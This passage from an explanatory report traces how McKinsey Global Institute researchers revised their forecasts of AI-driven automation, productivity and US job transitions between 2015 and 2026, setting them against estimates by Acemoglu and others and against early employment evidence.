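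A more recent survey gives his argument mixed support. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that productivity gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, as Bughin's theory requires. Yet the companies still expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies planned more of the cuts in routine clerical work, while smaller ones planned more of the additions in technical work. Because Bughin sampled mostly large companies, this difference is a reason for caution about his more hopeful reading.

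### Generative AI and "AI-first" companies

Bughin changed his mind about which work machines can do. In 2015, MGI's authors had suggested that automation might leave people with more creative work. Bughin (2023), in *How productive is GENERATIVE AI really?*, wrote that the new tools were automating creative tasks such as making images and writing software, which earlier AI had mostly not automated. But he thought that higher productivity would again produce more to share, and that the technology was "still far from replacing" human labour.

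His evidence came from people who code, produce content for media and advertising, or deal with customers. About 26 percent used generative AI in their jobs, and 16 percent used it at least once a day. Bughin estimated the gain for a company by multiplying the share of workers who use the tools daily, the share of their activities in which they use them, and the time they save on those activities. Among 100 employees, for example, 16 use the tools every day for about a third of their work and complete that part 30 to 60 percent faster. This saves the working time of 1.6 to 3.2 employees. Allowing for differences between occupations, he put the gain at 1 to 4 percent.

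The main uncertainty in this estimate is how far use will spread. If all 100 employees used the tools as the 16 did, the saving would be 10 to 20 percent.

Bughin gives no sample size, and although he calls the study an experiment, he describes no random assignment. The people who used the tools may have been those with the most to gain from them. He notes that the 1 to 4 percent exceeded recent productivity growth in Europe, but this comparison favors the tools because it sets a single improvement in three well-suited kinds of work against the yearly growth of whole economies.

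Later research with better data produced a similar estimate. In January 2026 Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimated in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that adopting AI raises a European company's labour productivity by 4 percent. They used data on more than 12,000 companies and predicted adoption in Europe from adoption by similar American companies, to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good companies to buy it. Their study covers AI in general and most of the economy outside finance, so it supports the rough scale of Bughin's estimate more than its details.

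Bughin (2024), in *What drives the corporate payoffs of using generative artificial intelligence?*, studied uses of generative AI in large enterprises. He found that it shortened tasks, lowered unit costs and improved results, but that a few companies received much of the benefit. He attributed the gap to differences in data access, AI talent and governance (the rules by which a company controls its data and AI systems). This agrees with the 2018 simulation, in which early adopters moved ahead of the rest. It also qualifies the 2023 model, because buying the tools early may not be enough for a company that lacks the data or staff to use them.

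In a nine-page working paper of October 2024, *Inside the Successful Make-up of ‘AI-first’ Organisations*, Bughin examined what the successful companies do differently. The journal version starts by noting that companies have adopted AI quickly but struggle to earn attractive returns on it. He studied global companies with "AI factory" programmes, which build and run AI systems across a business, and found that higher total productivity was associated with a change of strategy, firm governance of data and AI, a programme to develop employees' abilities, and a commitment to innovation.

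Such a list is useful to managers, but it cannot show that these practices caused the gains, because companies that are already productive can more easily afford all four. It also doesn't show whether the productive companies employ more people. Bughin and his MGI colleagues had blamed the delay on slow adoption, but by 2024 he saw it more as a problem of organisation.

### Lund at the International Finance Corporation

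Lund moved to the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. IFC's *Our Management Team* (2022) lists her as vice president for economics and private sector development as of 30 June 2022, and *Our Management Team* (2024) still includes her. She no longer holds the post, which IFC's *Organizational Structure* (2025) marks as vacant from 16 September 2025.

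At the IFC, Lund led the economists who assessed the risks of investing in a country and estimated in advance how much an investment would contribute to the country's development, according to Milken Institute's *Susan Marie Lund*. She was also responsible for blended concessional finance, which uses public money on easy terms to make risky projects acceptable to private investors. This work aimed to attract private capital to countries that have too little of it, whereas her MGI research had examined where workers such as waiters and clerks, mostly in rich countries, would go when their old jobs disappeared.

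Susan Lund's official World Bank biography mentions technology and the future of work only as part of her research before she joined the Bank. Her public record therefore shows a change of subject but no sign that she revised or withdrew her forecasts.

Others at the World Bank did study AI and jobs in poorer countries. *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* reports that AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries than in high-income ones. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* also showed a smaller effect in low-income countries. But in a joint paper on 135 countries, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank warn that disruption may reach developing economies before productivity gains do, because of gaps in digital access and differences in how people work.

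Lund wrote neither study, but both are relevant to her earlier work. In MGI's model, low wages protect workers only while machines cost more than the workers do. If the software in the records-clerk example cost $1 an hour instead of $8, even employers who pay $6 an hour would have a reason to buy it. Generative AI could therefore spread through offices in poorer countries sooner than a model based on expensive systems would predict, if those offices have reliable internet access.

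### Miremadi since 2018

Little is public about Miremadi's career or views after 2018. In September 2018 he spoke about AI and work at a conference in San Francisco. His speaker profile, O'Reilly's *Mehdi Miremadi* (2018), describes him as a McKinsey partner who co-led the firm's automation research and a centre in Chicago for demonstrating digital technology.

Miremadi, Chui and Manyika argued in a *McKinsey Quarterly* passage, reproduced by MBA Depot, that an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow may be of limited use even when it works correctly, especially where its decisions affect people's lives. In MGI's model of adoption, such a system could meet the technical standard for an activity and still replace no one, because a regulator or customer would not accept an unexplained answer.

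## How Chui, Madgavkar, Ellingrud and Mischke revised the estimates, 2022 to 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Chui and his colleagues to revise the rating that most affected their estimates, the one for understanding language. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023 with Chui as first author, kept the team's list of activities and capabilities but changed the earliest year in which technology might understand language as well as the median person from 2027 to 2023. It also brought forward the dates for other capabilities, including creativity and logical reasoning.

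The technical automation potential rose from about half of all working hours to between 60 and 70 percent. The rise roughly matched the team's 2015 calculation for machines with median ability in language. Activities that need this ability take up a quarter of all working time.

McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* breaks the new estimate down by kind of activity:

| Kind of activity | Potential without generative AI (%) | Potential with generative AI (%) |
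|---|---|---|
| Dealing with customers and other stakeholders | 24 | 45 |
| Processing data | 73 | 90.5 |
| Collecting data | 68 | 79 |
| Physical work in predictable surroundings | 72.5 | 73 |
| Physical work in unpredictable surroundings | 45 | 46 |

Generative AI barely changed the estimates of how much physical work could be automated. It nearly doubled the estimate for dealing with people, which Chui and his coauthors had ranked in 2016 among the hardest activities to automate, and raised the estimate for applying expertise by 34 percentage points. Generative AI therefore affects well-paid and highly educated workers most.

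The ratings also changed the adoption forecast. In the new midpoint scenario, machines do half of today's work by 2045, about a decade sooner than in the 2017 study. The date moved from about 2035 to 2030 in the fastest scenario and from about 2075 to 2060 in the slowest, so generative AI changed the model mainly by ruling out the slowest adoption.

### Twelve million Americans

In July 2023 Ellingrud, Madgavkar, Chui and four colleagues worked out what this meant for American workers, in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America*. Ellingrud told the McKinsey podcast that the arrival of generative AI and three years of workforce turmoil during the pandemic had prompted the study.

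The team expected that, without generative AI, machines would take over 21.5 percent of US working hours by 2030. Including generative AI raised the midpoint of the estimate to 29.5 percent. The team also estimated that 11.8 million workers would have to leave shrinking occupations by 2030, and that about nine million of them would move into a different category of work.

Generative AI explains less of the 11.8 million moves than one might expect, because it added most to automation, 14 to 16 percentage points, among groups the authors expected to keep growing: scientists and engineers, teachers, artists, and business and legal professionals. Almost ten million of the moves would be out of food service, sales and customer service, office support and factory production, where jobs had already disappeared during the pandemic. Workers in the lower-paid occupations were up to 14 times as likely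 to have to move as those in the best-paid ones.

Chui described this to Business Insider as a glass half empty or half full. He said the most vulnerable people were among the lower paid, but retraining could move them into higher-paying jobs, and he was confident that the country could manage it. McKinsey's *Will generative AI be good for US workers*, however, called the optimistic outcome plausible but far from guaranteed.

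Madgavkar and Chui returned to the subject in May 2024 with McKinsey's *A new future of work*, which compares Europe with the United States. The American figures barely changed. Europe might also need up to 12 million transitions, at twice its prepandemic pace. But McKinsey (2024) described the American number as "in line with the prepandemic norm", a much calmer assessment than in July 2023, when the authors had stressed that change was coming faster than they had expected.

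### The dispute over growth

According to the 2023 US study, generative AI could raise annual growth in output per hour by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points until 2030, and all automation together could lift that growth to 3 or 4 percent, provided that displaced workers found new work.

Acemoglu's 2024 paper was partly an answer to forecasts like this one, and he named MGI's among them. To reach his estimate, he took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that employers could profitably automate about 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27 percent on labour, which comes to roughly 14 percent of total costs, because labour is only part of the cost. The gain in total factor productivity is then

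4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade. He thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

MGI's range is for output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, MGI expected roughly ten times as much. The disagreement is mostly about the 23 percent, which Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision. Companies often have to pay for a separate vision system for each task, but they can use one language model for thousands of tasks. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about what he had allowed for ten years.

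None of MGI's four authors seems to have answered him in print. Their 2025 report on agents and robots avoids the dispute because it does not analyze effects on national output.

Mischke, who did not help write any of these automation reports, has studied growth through companies and investment. In *Investing in productivity growth* (2024), he and several MGI colleagues attributed much of the slowdown in rich countries since the financial crisis to weak investment. In *The power of one* (2025), he and his co-authors examined 8,300 large companies in Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that fewer than a hundred of them produced about two-thirds of the productivity gains. If AI follows the same pattern, national growth will depend less on how many companies use it than on whether a few large ones rebuild their business around it. Both sides' calculations average over tasks and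 occupations, so they don't capture this effect.

### *Agents, robots, and us*

In *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), again including Chui, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US working hours. "Agents", their word for all machines that do nonphysical work, could automate 44 percent, and "robots", which do physical work, could automate 13 percent. Nonphysical work fills about 65 percent of all hours, so agents could do about two-thirds of it. Physical work fills the other 35 percent, and robots could do a little over a third of that.

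The 57 percent is the late-scenario estimate for the United States. Experts disagree about what machines have already demonstrated, and the late scenario uses the more cautious judgements. The early scenario gives 65 percent for the United States and 60 to 70 percent for the world. The 57 percent is not directly comparable with the 60 to 70 percent from 2023, which is a wider estimate for the world, so the difference does not show that the estimate fell after two years of rapid progress in AI. The McKinsey Global Institute's companion study of ten European countries also uses the late scenario, which gives 58 percent.

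It is still odd that the estimate did not clearly rise. One reason may be that the remaining hours need abilities that better language models do little to provide. According to Yee and colleagues, about a third of nonphysical hours call for social and emotional skills, and most physical work needs dexterity that robots don't yet have. The choice of scenario also affects the headline figures. In 2017 MGI's most prominent job figures ran from the midpoint to the early scenario, but by 2025 the headline came from the cautious end of the range.

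Better-paid work is now little safer from automation than other work. Occupations that agents could mostly take over, such as accountants, software developers and lawyers, employ 30 percent of the workforce and pay $70,000 a year on average. Those that would remain mostly human, such as nurses and firefighters, employ 34 percent and pay $71,000. In 2015 the team had found a weak tendency for better-paid work to be safer.

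The authors also wrote that AI could unlock about $2.9 trillion of "economic value" a year in the United States by 2030. This figure is a sum of wages, not a forecast of extra output. The authors assumed that machines would take over about 27 percent of today's work hours by 2030, the midpoint scenario, and added up what employers paid for those hours in 2024. They didn't subtract the cost of buying or running the machines, or add the value of what people might do with the freed time.

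In the example of the records clerks, this is the $60 million in wages for the 3 million automated hours, before subtracting the $24 million that employers spend on software. The country produces no more than before if the clerks sit idle, but if they move to equally productive work, output grows by roughly their former wages minus the cost of the software.

About $1.4 trillion of the total comes from recent advances in generative AI and the rest from older technology. MGI's earlier method, which counted everything technically possible whatever the date, would give $6.4 trillion. The smaller total is an improvement because it at least allows for slow adoption.

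### *Workforce in motion*

The 2025 authors declined to estimate how many jobs would disappear or appear. Ten months later, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated both for the United States in *Workforce in motion*. In their base case, automation reduces demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth adds about 41 million. About 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million), 7 percent of the total, would have to change occupation.

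They expected machines to spread much faster than MGI had previously expected. Estrada (2026), in *Fortune*'s newsletter for finance chiefs, reported that AI could automate more than half of US working hours over the next decade, and about 80 percent of those in office and administrative support. These figures could describe what machines will be able to do by 2035 or what employers will actually use them to do. The second reading fits the calculation better, because only work that machines take over can reduce demand for labour.

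| Date of estimate | US hours that machines take over | Workers who must change occupation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 29.5% by 2030 | 11.8 million by 2030 |
| May 2024 | up to 30% by 2030 | almost 12 million by 2030 |
| November 2025 | 27% by 2030 | no estimate |
| September 2026 | more than half by 2035 | 11 million by 2035 |

The share of hours nearly doubled and the period grew longer, but the number of people who must move fell slightly, partly because of how hours are converted into jobs. In 2017 MGI converted them one for one. Under that rule, automating half of all hours in a workforce of nearly 160 million would displace almost 80 million workers. Ramírez and colleagues reject the rule, arguing that automating work does not translate directly into job losses, and arrive at 36 million.

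If machines took over half the hours worked by the 10,000 invented clerks, they would displace 5,000 clerks under the old rule. But if employers used a little over half of the saved time for more or better work, they would need only 2,300 fewer clerks. If growth again added 500 jobs for clerks, 1,800 would have to change occupation, fewer than the 2,500 in the earlier example, where machines took over only 30 percent of the hours.

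The new rule is more realistic than the old one, but it makes the result depend on a guess about what employers will do with saved time. New demand accounts for the rest of the result in the model, and most of it arises in occupations where people already work. The authors expect an ageing population to need care, data centres and infrastructure to need builders, and AI to create jobs "that we cannot yet imagine". AI may well create such jobs, as earlier technologies did, but nobody can check an estimate of that demand. The authors describe the results as "model outputs", not measurements of observed change.

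They nevertheless wrote that the change may require the largest and most sustained transformation of the workforce in American history. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reports that about 770,000 people a year would have to move into an entirely different field. That is 3.6 times the historical average, though 788,000 a year did so between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. By the wider count of 2023, which includes moves between related occupations, Americans made 8.6 million shifts in those three pandemic years and about 5.7 million in the three years before. The pre-pandemic rate was therefore about 1.9 million a year, higher than the 1.1 million a year that the new forecast implies. The two studies may not count shifts in the same way, but the claim of a record transformation depends heavily on counting only moves into entirely different fields.

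### Who has a route to a new job

In the 2026 study, the authors judged how hard each possible move would be by four conditions: whether the new occupation is growing, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether it pays at least as well, and how long any legally required credential takes to earn. Only one worker in seven has a direct route, with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half face what the authors call an "unpaved" route, with large gaps in skills, lower wages or additional credentials.

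Catlin (2026) and his McKinsey colleague Eric Kutcher describe three such moves in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*. An administrative assistant already does tasks that fill about 58 percent of a project manager's time and would earn much more in that job, but many employers ask for a degree and a certificate. A packager who moves into fabrication keeps about 52 percent of the skills and needs no credential. A dishwasher has only about 20 percent of a home health aide's skills and would enter a field where most jobs are badly paid. In 2021, Lund had hoped that short courses would open a similar move to restaurant workers.

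Employers ask for a credential in about 85 percent of growing jobs. The law requires one in 38 percent, and employers only prefer one in the other 47 percent. Catlin says these preferences make up nearly half of the credential problem, but 47 out of 85 is more than half, which strengthens his point that employers could remove much of the barrier themselves. They could do less about distance, since people can't do about 76 percent of the growing jobs remotely.

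Lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid ones to need a new occupation. In *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, Gioino (2026) reports a smaller gap between racial groups.

### Adoption and employment so far

Madgavkar said in May 2026 that 30 to 50 percent of work hours could change within three to five years. The lower end is close to MGI's forecasts for 2030, and the upper end is well above the 27 percent in the report she had co-written six months earlier. But she was not necessarily predicting faster automation, because hours can change without machines taking them over, for instance when a lawyer checks a draft instead of writing it.

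Since Chui moved to QuantumBlack, his work has been closer to what companies actually do. He has long co-written McKinsey's yearly survey on AI. The August 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026: On the road to ROI*, found that 40 percent of large companies were scaling agents, up from 27 percent. This is evidence of faster adoption, but it doesn't test MGI's estimate that agents could do 44 percent of work hours. In surveys of this kind, "agents" usually means AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, a much narrower class than MGI's, and a company can be scaling them while they do a tiny share of its work.

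By early 2026, research had found little overall damage to employment from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Aldasoro and colleagues studied European companies and found no short-run fall in employment. Yee and colleagues point out that the number of American radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace, grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. These findings fit MGI's view that machines change jobs more often than they eliminate them. But most of the data come from a time when workers used AI as an assistant, before companies began to give it long tasks, so they are weak evidence about 2035.

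The clearest warning is a fall in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as programming and customer service. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to examine employment after generative AI spread. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

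MGI's count of transitions would largely exclude this kind of change. The 11 million are people who already work in a shrinking occupation and have to leave it. If a law firm keeps its lawyers but stops hiring graduates, nobody has to change occupation, and the people harmed are the graduates who never get a first job.
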